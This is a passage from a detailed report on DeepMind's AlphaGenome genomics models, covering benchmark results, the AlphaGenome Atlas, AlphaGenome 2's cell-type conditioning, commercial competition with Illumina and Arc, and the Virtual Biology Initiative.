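| End of the RNA, after the coding part | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star) |
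| Coding DNA, with a change to the protein | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star) |
| Start of the RNA, before the coding part | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star) |

The gains are largest for variants that do not change the protein's amino acids, and doctors have the least help with these variants. Splicing probably explains much of the lead in the top two rows, because GPN-Star does not predict splicing.

AVI has the same advantage here as PrimateAI-3D and AlphaMissense, because DeepMind trained it on population frequencies, which ClinVar's experts also use. Switzerland Omics points out more broadly that ClinVar and the prediction programs draw on overlapping evidence, so agreement between them is partly circular.

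Experiments on edited cells avoid this. In saturation genome editing, researchers make every possible single-letter change to part of a gene in living cells and measure how well the gene still works. DeepMind compared AVI with other scores on ten such experiments that it had kept out of training, and AVI had the highest rank correlation in eight.

### A missed diagnosis

The GREGoR Consortium, a group of American research centres, looks for the causes of rare diseases that ordinary genetic tests have failed to explain. In cases the consortium had already solved, AVI ranked the causal variant among the patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, according to Kahn. CADD, the older program, did so 12.5% of the time.

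Out of 200 such patients, AVI would have put the right variant in its top 50 for 59 of them, and CADD for 25. This is a large improvement on an established tool, but someone who checked only AVI's top 50 would still have missed the variant in the other 141 patients. In practice, doctors also look at the symptoms and the parents' DNA, which can rule out most candidates.

Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute then used AVI on unsolved cases. One patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe epilepsy that harms brain development. AVI pointed to a variant that earlier research had overlooked in DNM1, a gene that nerve cells need to pass signals to one another.

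Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's score. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site in a version of the gene's RNA that only the brain makes, lengthening the protein by 13 amino acids. The consortium had already examined RNA from the patient's blood, but the result was inconclusive because blood contains hardly any of this version.

Laboratory experiments confirmed the false splice site. The researchers also altered 265 letters of the gene in every possible way, tested the resulting 796 variants in five cell lines, and measured which splice site the cells used. Several nearby variants had similar effects. The patient's variant now counts as "likely pathogenic", the second-highest of the five standard categories.

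On those 796 variants, AlphaGenome's splicing score had an auPRC of 0.943, against 0.940 for SpliceAI and 0.939 for Pangolin. The older programs could therefore have predicted the splicing in this stretch of DNA just as well. The Atlas helped by ranking the variant against all the patient's others, whatever kind of damage they might do, and by showing that the effect was in the brain.

### Rare variants in 54,000 people

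Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas to look for rare non-coding variants that change the amounts of proteins in the blood. The data came from the UK Biobank, which has the genomes and health records of half a million volunteers. Hawkes had measurements of 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 of them.

If only three people carry a variant, no statistical test can show what it does. Geneticists therefore group the rare variants in a region and compare the people who carry any of them with those who carry none. This works badly when most variants in the group do nothing. Suppose a region has 526 rare variants, each with the same number of carriers, and only four of them matter. If each of the four lowers a protein by 1.73 standard deviations, the average effect in all carriers is

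(4 / 526) × 1.73 = 0.013 standard deviations

which is far too small to notice. If someone can pick out the right four in advance, the effect is 1.73.

The study tested 526 variants near PLA2G7, a gene with links to ageing. With all of them included, even a test suited to groups with few active members gave a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which was not significant given how many tests the study ran. Filtering the variants with JARVIS, an older score, left 33 and lowered the p-value to 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Keeping only the top 1% of AVI scores left four variants, with a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ and an average effect of −1.73 standard deviations.

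Across all the proteins, filtering with the Atlas produced 22% more associations between groups of rare non-coding variants and protein levels. Hawkes also used the filter to study body mass index and found 19 regions that may affect it.

These results are good evidence that high-scoring variants are more likely than others to have an effect, but weaker evidence of AlphaGenome's own accuracy. As Switzerland Omics points out, AVI also uses conservation and population data, so its success as a filter doesn't show that AlphaGenome predicted the right effect in the right tissue. Hawkes, Covill and Zeitlinger all worked with DeepMind on the Atlas, so other groups still need to repeat these tests on their own data.

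### A second AlphaFold database?

DeepMind presented the Atlas as a repeat of what it had done for proteins. In the announcement, Kohli and Avsec's team compared it with the AlphaFold database. The Atlas is more than 30 times larger in bytes, and researchers can use either one without writing code. AlphaGenome's programming interface did require code, and about 9,000 researchers had used it, compared with millions for the AlphaFold database.

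The catalogue is new in showing users which measurement a variant is likely to change, and in which tissue. Pushmeet Kohli told reporters that any researcher could now, for the first time, see a comprehensive map of human genetic variation "by simply opening a browser". He compared it to the Human Genome Project, saying of that project, "we bought the book, but we did not understand how to read it". Geneticists have looked up precomputed scores for variants for many years, and GPN-Star's developers had already published theirs for the whole genome.

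The two databases differ most in how reliable their entries are. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* calls the Atlas a successor to the AlphaFold database "in some ways" but "far less accurate". Žiga Avsec agreed that its predictions are less accurate overall than AlphaFold's. He told reporters that AlphaGenome does well on variants that affect splicing or promoters but can miss others, particularly in enhancers. He said the predictions could point researchers in the right direction but were not "the universal truth".

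AlphaFold also marks the parts of a structure that may be wrong. AVI measures the size of the predicted impact, not confidence in the prediction, so a low score in a distant enhancer could mean either that the variant is harmless or that AlphaGenome failed to predict its effect.

The Atlas covers one change at a time in the reference genome, so it can't show what two variants do together. According to the paper, the model also captures indirect effects poorly. If a variant reduces the amount of a transcription factor, the activity of hundreds of genes on other chromosomes may change, but AlphaGenome analyses only the 1 Mb around the variant. DeepMind has not validated the Atlas for clinical use and describes it as one part of the evidence for a diagnosis. The Atlas is free for academic research, but companies need a licence.

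Geneticists welcomed the convenience. Jonathan Sebat of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that his laboratory would no longer have to compute anything: "We literally can just look up everything." Ewan Birney, who directs EMBL-EBI, said the institute was adding AVI to its Variant Effect Predictor, which many laboratories already use to annotate variants. Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute told Live Science that AVI "looks like a great resource" (*Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*). Live Science describes Findlay as uninvolved, though DeepMind's announcement thanks him, among others, for support and feedback.

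Kircher, whose experiments supplied the reporter-assay data, said the Atlas would not replace experiments or the assessment of individual patients. Switzerland Omics asks for a larger test, in which researchers would choose variants that nobody has explained and write down what AlphaGenome predicts each one will do, in which cells and by how much, before making the changes in the laboratory. The blog argues that this is reasonable to expect, given DeepMind's money and partners.

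## November 2026: AlphaGenome 2 and predictions for single cell types

On 11 November 2026, two months after the Atlas, DeepMind released AlphaGenome 2. In the paper on the new model, Gayoso and colleagues write that the first AlphaGenome "struggles to distinguish closely related cell types". DeepMind tried to fix this by making the cell type part of the input and adding single-cell measurements to the training data.

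### Why the first model blurred cell types together

The first AlphaGenome was trained on bulk measurements, in which a laboratory measures all the cells in a piece of tissue or a dish together. An enhancer might be open in only one kind of immune cell, which makes up 5% of a blood sample. In a bulk measurement, its signal would be a twentieth as strong as in a pure sample of those cells, and the track would not show which cells it came from.

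The network's design added to the problem. The first model computes a single description of the DNA and derives all 5,930 human tracks from it at once. This is efficient but leaves little capacity for each track, according to *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (2026), a detailed post on a Korean programmers' forum.

The cell-line test by Bjerregaard and colleagues, which used mutations in 128 control elements, shows the resulting weakness. The first AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with a mutation's average effect in K562 (blood) and HepG2 (liver) cells. Their correlation with the difference between the two lines was 0.40, which was still the best in that comparison. If a mutation lowers activity by 4 units in one line and 2 in the other, a model that predicts a drop of 3 in both gets the average right but misses the difference. Two kinds of T cell would probably be harder to tell apart,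 because they are more alike than blood and liver cells.

Other groups had already trained models on single-cell data or given models the cell type as an input. Gayoso and colleagues argue that nobody had shown a large improvement from either change alone.

### One condition at a time

AlphaGenome 2 takes in 1 Mb of human or mouse DNA and a condition, which can be a tissue, a cell line, a cell type or a cell state. (A resting T cell and a T cell activated by a vaccine are the same type in different states.) The model then predicts tracks for that condition only.

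Inside the network, a condition is a list of 256 numbers. The model has learned one such list for every tissue and cell type in its reference catalogue. It uses the list to adjust the values that it calculates from the DNA:

adjusted value = scale × original value + offset

The scale and offset depend on the condition, and the scale is always between −1 and 1. Suppose one of the network's values measures how well the DNA matches the pattern that GATA transcription factors attach to. The table shows invented numbers for the same stretch of DNA in two cell types.

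| Condition | Original value | Scale | Offset | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-cell precursor, which depends on a GATA protein | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Nerve cell without GATA proteins | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Later layers therefore receive a strong signal in the first case and almost none in the second. Before training, the scale is about 0.76 for every condition, so the model does not distinguish between cell types until it learns how they differ.

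AlphaGenome 2 makes these adjustments in every block of the network, starting with the first layers that process the DNA. DeepMind also trained versions that received the condition only in the decoder or only at the output, and these were hardly better than a model with no condition. *AlphaGenome 2 출시* reports that most of the improvement came from the encoder and the transformer. This is likely because the transformer connects enhancers to distant genes. Without the cell type as input, it has to connect them in a way that suits every cell type at once, and the later layers can't easily undo that.

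The drawback is that each condition needs its own run. The first model could score a variant on all its tracks with two predictions, one for the original letter and one for the changed letter. AlphaGenome 2 needs 2 × 28 = 56 predictions to compare a variant's effects in 28 cell types.

The new design can also fill gaps in the data. In the first model, each track had its own output, so a cell type in which nobody had measured a histone mark had no track for that mark. AlphaGenome 2 has an output for each kind of measurement and can combine it with any condition. After training on a histone mark in many cell types and on RNA from a rare cell type, it can estimate the mark in the rare cell type too. Such estimates are useful for deciding which experiment to do next, but they are hardest to check where they are most useful, in cell types where nobody has measured the mark.

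### Conditions from a new experiment

Users can also create a condition from their own data. In single-cell RNA sequencing, a laboratory labels the RNA from each cell before mixing the samples, so it can later count how much RNA each cell made from each gene. A user can give AlphaGenome 2 the counts from up to 256 cells at a time. A second network, the cell encoder, compresses the counts into a short list of numbers, and a small adapter converts that list into the form the main network uses for conditions. The user doesn't have to retrain any part of the model.

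DeepMind tried this on cells that were new to the model, from a study of an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19. AlphaGenome 2 distinguished T cells that the vaccine had activated from resting ones. Лищук (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2*, a Russian news report, that the model also predicted that a variant associated with severe Covid-19 disturbs gene activity more in the activated cells. This prediction is a hypothesis for a laboratory to test, and a bulk measurement of blood would have been unlikely to suggest it.

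### The data and the four stages of training

The bulk data are still there, and DeepMind added three kinds of measurement from more specific groups of cells:

- 3,977 tracks of RNA and open chromatin come from 36 single-cell studies of humans and mice. One cell gives very few counts, so DeepMind added up the counts from all cells of the same type.
- Methylation data cover 185 human conditions. Methylation is a chemical tag that cells attach to some of the Cs in their DNA, often where they keep genes switched off. The first model did not predict it.
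- Single-cell RNA counts come from a collection of 107 million human cells, from which DeepMind drew samples for the last stage of training.

Training had four stages:

1. In pre-training, eight models with different random starting weights learned to predict the tracks for all the reference conditions.

2. In condition refinement, DeepMind froze most of each model and continued to train only the lists that represent the conditions and the layers that calculate the scales and offsets. This improved how the models distinguish cell types without changing the rest of what they had learned about DNA.

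3. In distillation, a single student learned to reproduce the average of the eight models' predictions on randomly mutated DNA. The first AlphaGenome learned in the same way, but from 64 teachers.

4. In post-training, DeepMind froze the student and connected it to the cell encoder. The encoder had already learned to compress a cell's RNA counts and reconstruct them. This stage taught the system to turn that compressed form into a condition that the student could use.

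The model is still trained on DNA from only two reference genomes. The new data show how the same sequence is used in many more cell types, but they contain no examples of how the same cell type behaves when one letter of the DNA is different.

### The TenK10K test

The TenK10K study uses single-cell measurements from a large group of people to look for eQTLs separately within each type of blood cell. DeepMind's test covers 28 types of immune cell.

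A list of causal variants from TenK10K, like one from any eQTL study, depends on statistical estimates. It probably includes some variants that aren't causal and misses some that are, so even a perfect model might not get a perfect score.

DeepMind compared AlphaGenome 2 with a version of the first model that it had trained further on single-cell data, a stronger baseline than the published model. With precision set at 90%, meaning that 90% of the variants a model flagged were causal, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of all the causal variants (its recall) and the further-trained first model found 16%.

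In a test with 1,000 causal variants, AlphaGenome 2 would find 300. Since 90% of the variants it flagged would be causal, it would flag 300 / 0.9 = 333 in all, 33 of them wrongly. The table compares these figures with the first model's.

| Result | First AlphaGenome, with extra training | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal variants found | 160 | 300 |
| Causal variants missed | 840 | 700 |
| Other variants wrongly flagged | 18 | 33 |
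| All variants flagged | 178 | 333 |

Nearly doubling the number of causal variants found without lowering precision is a large improvement. Because of the extra training, the single-cell data alone probably don't explain it. AlphaGenome 2 still misses 70% of the causal variants at this cut-off. A researcher could lower the cut-off to find more of them, but would also get more false alarms.

The 90% also depends on how many non-causal variants the test contains. Suppose it contained 1,000, so that the 33 false alarms were 3.3% of them. With the same cut-off, a set of 1,000 causal variants and 10,000 others would produce about 333 false alarms, and only 300 / 633 = 47% of the flagged variants would be causal. In a patient's whole genome, harmless variants outnumber the causal one by far more than ten to one.

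DeepMind also reports an improvement in predicting the direction of the effects, from 23% to 43%, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026). These figures are probably the share of effects that each model could identify together with their direction, since guessing the direction alone would be right 50% of the time. Models before AlphaGenome were often wrong about whether a variant raises or lowers expression, so this improvement matters as much as the higher recall.

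DeepMind's strongest claim is that AlphaGenome 2 predicted variant effects in new datasets better than specialised models trained directly on the same groups of people. Gayoso and colleagues report that it did so without further training, using conditions inferred from the cells. If other laboratories confirm this, a group with a small single-cell experiment won't need to train its own model.

### Enhancers and disease variants

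AlphaGenome 2 was also better at matching distant enhancers to the genes they control than specialised single-cell models and the first AlphaGenome with further training. Distant enhancers had been a weak point since Enformer. DeepMind used the new model to predict these links across the genome in hundreds of human cell types.

It also scored nearly 7 million variants that are common or associated with a trait. These are fewer than one in a thousand of the 9 billion variants in the Atlas, but they are the ones that studies of common diseases usually find. Such studies compare people with and without a disease and typically identify a block of suspect variants in non-coding DNA. For each variant, the new catalogue is meant to suggest whether it is causal, which gene it affects, whether it raises or lowers that gene's expression, and in which cells.

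DeepMind's main example is a variant linked to inflammatory bowel disease, in a long stretch of DNA without genes called a gene desert. The British scientist James Lee and colleagues had shown in the laboratory that it makes the gene ETS2 too active in gut macrophages, a type of immune cell. DeepMind gave seven candidate variants from the region to AlphaGenome 2. The model picked out the one Lee's group had identified and correctly predicted the gene and cell type, according to 文婷 (2026), in *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

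This is a harder test than the TAL1 example for the first model, where the mutations were close to the gene and DeepMind chose the tracks in advance. A random guess would pick the right variant one time in seven, and would also have to get the gene and the cell type right. But this is again a single case with a published answer, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed in a region nobody has explained. DeepMind has also used the model to look for causal variants in type 2 diabetes, where many regions remain unexplained.

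### What scientists said, and which criticisms remain

Lee told Nature that DeepMind had computed in 30 minutes what had taken Lee's group a year and a half of experiments. The experiments also proved the mechanism, which a prediction can't do. 文婷 reports that Sarah Teichmann of the University of Cambridge, who co-founded the Human Cell Atlas, was most excited that the model adapts to new single-cell data without retraining, even when there are only a few cells. Projects like the Human Cell Atlas have described cells in great detail but rarely include enough people to show what effects variants have, so a model that can predict those effects would make their data much more useful.

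Both comments came within about a day of the release, too soon for thorough outside tests. The benchmark by Bjerregaard and colleagues also appeared in November, but it tests the first AlphaGenome. DeepMind again chose and ran the tests itself, so Aldo Faisal's January request for evaluations that others specify in advance still applies.

AlphaGenome 2 weakens Peter Koo's argument that models were approaching the limit of existing data. Much of its new material came from single-cell studies that laboratories had already done, and a better network extracted more from them. Koo's point may still hold for data that only describe cells as they are. In a January statement to the Science Media Centre, Ben Lehner had asked for larger and better standardised datasets. Combining 36 studies gives the model more data but doesn't make the original experiments more uniform.

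AlphaGenome 2's advances are in gene expression and open chromatin, so they don't address Steven Salzberg's complaint to The New York Times about unreliable lists of splice sites. A cut-off with 90% precision on a known test gives users some idea of how far to trust the top-ranked variants, but it is much less informative about the uncertainty of individual predictions than AlphaFold's confidence score.

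Newzroom dot Africa raised a newer concern, that DeepMind does not state how many of its single-cell profiles come from people of African ancestry. This may have little effect on what the model learned about DNA, because it was trained on a reference genome rather than the donors' own genomes. A lack of African data is more likely to affect the catalogue of 7 million variants. More than 90% of the studies that link variants to traits looked at people of European descent, according to a 2025 review that the article cites, so variants that matter mainly in African populations are less likely to have a known association with a trait. Researchers can still submit such variants to the model.

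The most important remaining objection is Katherine Pollard's, that medicine needs predictions for a person's whole genome. AlphaGenome 2 is much better at predicting where in the body a single variant acts. But DeepMind's main tests still score variants separately, so they don't show whether the model can predict the combined effect of the millions of genetic differences between two people.

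## 2026: press accounts of a race, and the evidence for and against one

A few articles treated DeepMind's work on AlphaGenome as part of a race to master the genome, but they differed on who the other competitors were.

### Who described a race

The clearest account of a race appeared in the stock-market pages of the Observer-Reporter (2026), a Pennsylvania newspaper, on the day Nature published the AlphaGenome paper. It reports that Goldman Sachs analysts think Alphabet has an advantage because it owns the chips, the research laboratory and the cloud service. It also says Microsoft and Nvidia are "racing to replicate" this. In this account, they are competing for revenue from drug companies, which would pay to use AlphaGenome through Google Cloud.

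On that day no drug company could have used AlphaGenome commercially, because DeepMind's terms prohibited it. The two companies are also poor examples of rivals to DeepMind. Nvidia helped build Evo 2, but DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaGenome on Nvidia's processors. None of the comparisons described so far includes a Microsoft model. The article is really about competition in chips and cloud computing, for which genomics is one more market.

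Other articles discuss AlphaGenome alongside a second model but describe little competition. *The "GPT Moment" for Biology* (2026), on a technology news site, presents the work of DeepMind and IBM Research as signs of the same shift in biology. IBM is developing a set of models for drug discovery and for genetic variation across populations. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Crack the Rules of Gene Regulation* pairs AlphaGenome with a much smaller model that a Dutch team published within days of it. The timing was a coincidence, since journals usually take months to review a paper.

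Most of the better-known coverage did not describe a race. The New York Times, Scientific American, AFP and Smithsonian magazine's *Google Researchers Say Their New A.I. Tool AlphaGenome Can Help Decode* discussed what the model might do for research, as did Jarvis in *Even tech skeptics can cheer AI's promise in decoding the 'dark genome'*. The closest thing to a competitor in Scientific American's report is David Kelley of Calico, which Alphabet owns. Accounts of a race seem to have been uncommon and to have come mainly from sites that cover technology and markets.

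### Three claims to be ahead

The developers' own statements support the idea of a race more than the press accounts did. Farh (2025), who runs AI at Illumina, writes in *Illumina leads the industry in genomic AI* that the company has been developing "the world's leading genomic AI algorithms for seven years and counting", and that for many of its peers genomics is "crowded among several other projects". The article names no peer, but the description fits Google. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* claims instead that Evo 2 "generalizes across more known biology than any other model to date".

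| Developer | Claim | Basis | What the basis leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AlphaGenome matches or beats the best outside model in 25 of 26 variant tests | Tests that DeepMind chose and ran | The size of each lead, which is often small |
| Illumina | It leads the industry in genomic AI | Mainly PrimateAI-3D's results against 15 other methods | Non-coding DNA, and every model since mid-2023 |
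| Arc Institute | Evo 2 covers more of biology than any other model | Training on more than 100,000 species | Accuracy on the control of human genes |

All three claims could be true at once, because they are about different things.

Illumina's evidence is the most detailed. According to Farh, the company compared PrimateAI-3D with 15 other methods on six clinical benchmarks, using data from the UK Biobank and from people with developmental disorders, autism or congenital heart disease. PrimateAI-3D came first in every category, and no competitor came second in more than one. But Illumina published the comparison in June 2023, three months before DeepMind released AlphaMissense, so it could not include that strong rival. GPN-Star has since outperformed both models on UK Biobank traits.

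Illumina says its three models together can double the diagnostic yield. Farh also says the baseline is a search limited to variants that cut a protein short. These are among the easiest harmful variants to recognise. The doubling may well be real, but it doesn't show an advantage over AlphaGenome or any other model.

The order of the releases does not show that one developer hurried because of another. Arc released Evo 2 in February 2025, DeepMind followed with AlphaGenome in June, and Illumina published PromoterAI that summer. But DeepMind had begun its project in 2019, the year Illumina published SpliceAI. When Pushmeet Kohli explained how DeepMind chooses problems, Kohli cited how soon scientists expected a solution and did not mention any rival's timetable.

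### A real contest, over a different problem

Arc does run a competition with scores and a winner. *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'* (Greenwood, 2026) describes it as an annual contest to advance the science behind a virtual cell, a computer model that predicts how a whole cell will behave. Entrants predict the results of experiments that Arc has kept hidden, much as in CASP.

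Illumina's BioInsight AI Lab won the second Virtual Cell Challenge in November 2026 with a score of 0.4399, as DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reported. About 1,500 competitors took part, according to AiSeek's *Illumina’s BioInsight AI Lab wins the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Illumina combined a new algorithm, CellularAI, with its own Billion Cell Atlas, which records how more than 200 disease-relevant cell lines respond when researchers alter genes with CRISPR.

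A virtual-cell model has to predict how switching off one gene changes the activity of others across the genome. AlphaGenome solves a different problem and captures such indirect effects poorly, so Illumina's win doesn't show whether Illumina is better or worse than DeepMind at predicting the effects of variants.

The top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers, according to DeepTech's headline. If that pattern holds, a company with a large private collection of measurements could beat one with a better-designed network. Peter Koo and Ben Lehner made a similar point about genome models in January, when they called for better data.

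### What drug companies would pay for

ETS2, the gene in DeepMind's bowel disease example, illustrates the commercial interest. If too much ETS2 activity in macrophages contributes to the disease, a drug might help by reducing the gene's effects in those cells. A drug company that could trust AlphaGenome 2 to find such links would have a cheap way to choose which genes to work on. It would still have to find and test a drug, which takes most of the time and money.

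Illumina is building a business around this demand. BioInsight, which it announced in autumn 2025, combines its software, AI, data partnerships with drug companies and work on national genome projects. Farh names AstraZeneca as a partner. According to the Observer-Reporter, leaders of AstraZeneca and Roche, among others, spoke about the promise of tools like AlphaGenome at an investor conference in January 2026. Illumina and Google may therefore end up selling to the same customers. Illumina also has reason to look for new income. AiSeek noted that the company reported layoffs in San Diego and mixed business conditions around the time it won Arc's contest.

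Alphabet can earn money from AlphaGenome in two ways, through Google Cloud, where Kohli is chief scientist, and through Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Demis Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Isomorphic could use AlphaGenome's predictions about genes to choose drug targets, and AlphaFold 3, which it developed with DeepMind, to study how a drug might attach to them.

Arc is a nonprofit backed by large donations, so it can give its model away. Its partner Nvidia sells processors and gains when more people run large models, whoever made them. Nvidia is hard to place in a race because it supplies most of the competitors. It also works with Illumina on software for analysing biological data.

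### Access

If DeepMind, Illumina and Arc are competing for users, the terms of access matter as much as accuracy. A developer can offer an API, which lets a user's program send DNA sequences to the developer's computers and get predictions back. The developer controls how much each person can use the model, and can change or withdraw it. If the developer releases the weights, users can run and adapt the model on their own machines, and hospitals can use it without sending patients' DNA sequences elsewhere. If the developer also releases the training data and code, another group can repeat the work from the beginning and check it.

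| Date | Release | Form | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Evo 2 | Weights, code and training data | Open to anyone, including companies |
| June 2025 | AlphaGenome | API | Non-commercial research |
| January 2026 | AlphaGenome | Code and weights | Code open, weights for non-commercial use |
| September 2026 | AlphaGenome Atlas | Website and downloads | Free for academic research, with a licence for companies |
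| November 2026 | AlphaGenome 2 | API | DeepMind runs the model for users |

DeepMind made AlphaGenome more open between June 2025 and January 2026, as Avsec and Latysheva had said it would when they announced the API. It went back to an API for AlphaGenome 2, but this may be temporary, since the first model also started that way.

The Atlas brought the first clear commercial offer. Constantin (2026), in *Google's map of every possible DNA typo*, reported that companies would get access through Google Cloud. Even Isomorphic Labs needs a commercial licence, according to Fortune (2026), although Alphabet owns both it and DeepMind. This shows that DeepMind separates the free scientific resource from the commercial one quite strictly. Isomorphic's rivals may therefore be able to buy the same predictions. For now, Alphabet seems to prefer selling them widely to reserving them for Isomorphic.

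Illumina makes a similar distinction for PromoterAI's ready-made scores, but Arc does not. The Decoder describes Arc's model, Evo 2, as completely open source. In the year after its release, people downloaded the model over 88,000 times from the code-sharing site GitHub and over 100,000 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the Arc Institute. They downloaded the training data more than 48,000 times. About 9,000 researchers had used AlphaGenome's API by September 2026. These figures don't show which model is more popular, because one person or automated program can download the same file many times.

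DeepMind's restrictions may not protect it for long, because AlphaGenome was fairly cheap to train. One training run took four hours on 256 chips, and DeepMind needed 64 teachers:

4 hours × 256 chips × 64 models ≈ 65,500 chip-hours

This leaves out the student and all the failed experiments along the way. Evo 2 trained for several months on more than 2,000 processors. If "several" means three, that comes to

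90 days × 24 hours × 2,000 processors ≈ 4.3 million processor-hours

or about 66 times as much. The chips are of different makes, so the ratio is rough, but a large drug company could afford the smaller amount. It would also need engineers who can build such a model, and the experimental data, most of which are free.

### The data that everyone uses

AlphaGenome learned from four collections, all built by large groups of scientists who shared the results:

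- ENCODE, which the US government funds, catalogues working parts of the genome. It measures open chromatin, histone marks, transcription factor binding and RNA in many cell types.
- GTEx measured gene expression in dozens of tissues from people who had donated them after death, and recorded the donors' DNA as well.
- FANTOM5, led by the Japanese institute RIKEN, mapped where cells start copying DNA into RNA.
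- 4D Nucleome, another American programme, studies how DNA folds inside the nucleus. Its contact maps are the basis of AlphaGenome's predictions of DNA contacts.

Calico's models use much of the same data, as do some of the outside tests. Developers who train on these collections gain no advantage from the data themselves, which may be one reason the best models often get similar scores.

DeepMind also collaborated with other groups, building Enformer with Calico and working with outside institutes on the Atlas. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Lehner said AlphaGenome brought together ideas from many scientists. AlphaGenome was most often compared with Calico's Borzoi, so part of the supposed race was between two companies with the same owner.

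Private data could change this. Illumina sequenced more than 800 primates from 233 species for PrimateAI-3D. The company now also has the Billion Cell Atlas and belongs to the Alliance for Genomic Discovery, whose members share proprietary data with one another. Arc's contest suggests that such collections can determine who wins, at least for virtual cells.

### The Virtual Biology Initiative

In October 2026 several supposed competitors agreed to jointly pay for new data. Biohub, a research organisation that Priscilla Chan founded with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had started the Virtual Biology Initiative in April. The initiative aims to measure how cells of many kinds respond to interventions such as drugs or changes to genes, and to make the results available to everyone for training AI models. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build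 foundational data* (2026) puts the total commitment at $1.8 billion.

| Contributor | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new measuring technology, $100 million for research elsewhere |
| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurements, modelling and computing |
| US National Institutes of Health | More than $500 million | Existing data sets, from money already spent |
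| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | New technology and data sets |

The headline figure includes earlier federal spending, counted as the National Institutes of Health's contribution. Without it, about $1.3 billion is left for new work. Biohub had already announced its own $500 million in April, so the October announcement added roughly $800 million in new commitments. The three companies account for $300 million of that, or 38%. Biohub does not say how much each company is contributing.

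Max Jaderberg, the president of Isomorphic Labs, said the data needed go beyond "what any single organization can produce today". The partners also include the Broad Institute, the Wellcome Sanger Institute, the Gladstone Institutes and the Human Cell Atlas, which will help plan the science, and Nvidia, which will provide computing expertise. Biohub is working on common standards and a single point of access, which addresses part of Lehner's complaint about the data.

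The initiative is strong evidence that these organisations don't want to compete over this kind of data, but weaker evidence that they don't compete at all. Companies in many industries share the cost of something they all need and then use it to make rival products. Isomorphic is helping to pay for data that other drug companies can use, presumably because it expects to do more with the data than they will. The initiative is aimed at models of whole cells, so only some of the measurements will benefit genome models.

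### What a finish line would have to be

The word "race" fit the late 1990s, when the company Celera tried to sequence the human genome before the public Human Genome Project did. Both sides wanted the same string of about 3 billion letters, and anyone could check how much of it each had. They announced their drafts together in June 2000.

The genome models have no such common goal. DeepMind's paper describes a model that predicts laboratory tracks from DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) is about predicting the effects of changes in any species and composing new biological systems. If Arc's model designed a working bacterium, AlphaGenome would be no further behind at explaining a patient's variant. Google and Illumina are competing to win drug companies as customers, and all the developers are competing for users, but they mostly lack the shared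 goal that "race" implies.

A contest could set a finish line for one part of the problem. It would need a single question, such as which gene a variant affects, in which cell type, and whether it raises or lowers expression. Developers would have to submit predictions before a laboratory made the changes in cells. The organisers would also have to set the pass mark in advance, and the fairest one is probably the level of agreement between two laboratories' results. CASP's informal threshold of 90 follows the same principle.

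With invented numbers, suppose the test has 1,000 variants. The second laboratory agrees with the first on all three parts of the answer for 850 of them, and a simple rule, such as always choosing the nearest gene, gets 50 right. A model that gets 450 right has covered

(450 − 50) / (850 − 50) = 50%

of the distance. At 100%, running the model would be as informative as repeating the experiment, and it would make sense to say that someone had finished.

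Sequence-to-function models are best suited to this contest, and two of the strongest, AlphaGenome and Borzoi, come from Alphabet companies. InstaDeep's NTv3 and models from university groups could compete with them. Illumina's three models could compete on splicing and promoters but would be of little use for distant enhancers. Evo 2 couldn't compete by itself, because its score for a variant doesn't specify a gene, cell type or direction of effect.

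Even the winner would have solved the problem only for single variants. Predictions about a person's whole genome, or about who becomes ill, would need separate tests with their own hidden answers.

The main practical obstacle is getting enough unpublished experiments. CASP can use structures that laboratories were going to measure anyway, but someone would have to pay to edit a thousand variants into several cell types. The Virtual Biology Initiative has the money and laboratories to do this, but its partners would have to be willing to withhold some results until the predictions had been submitted.
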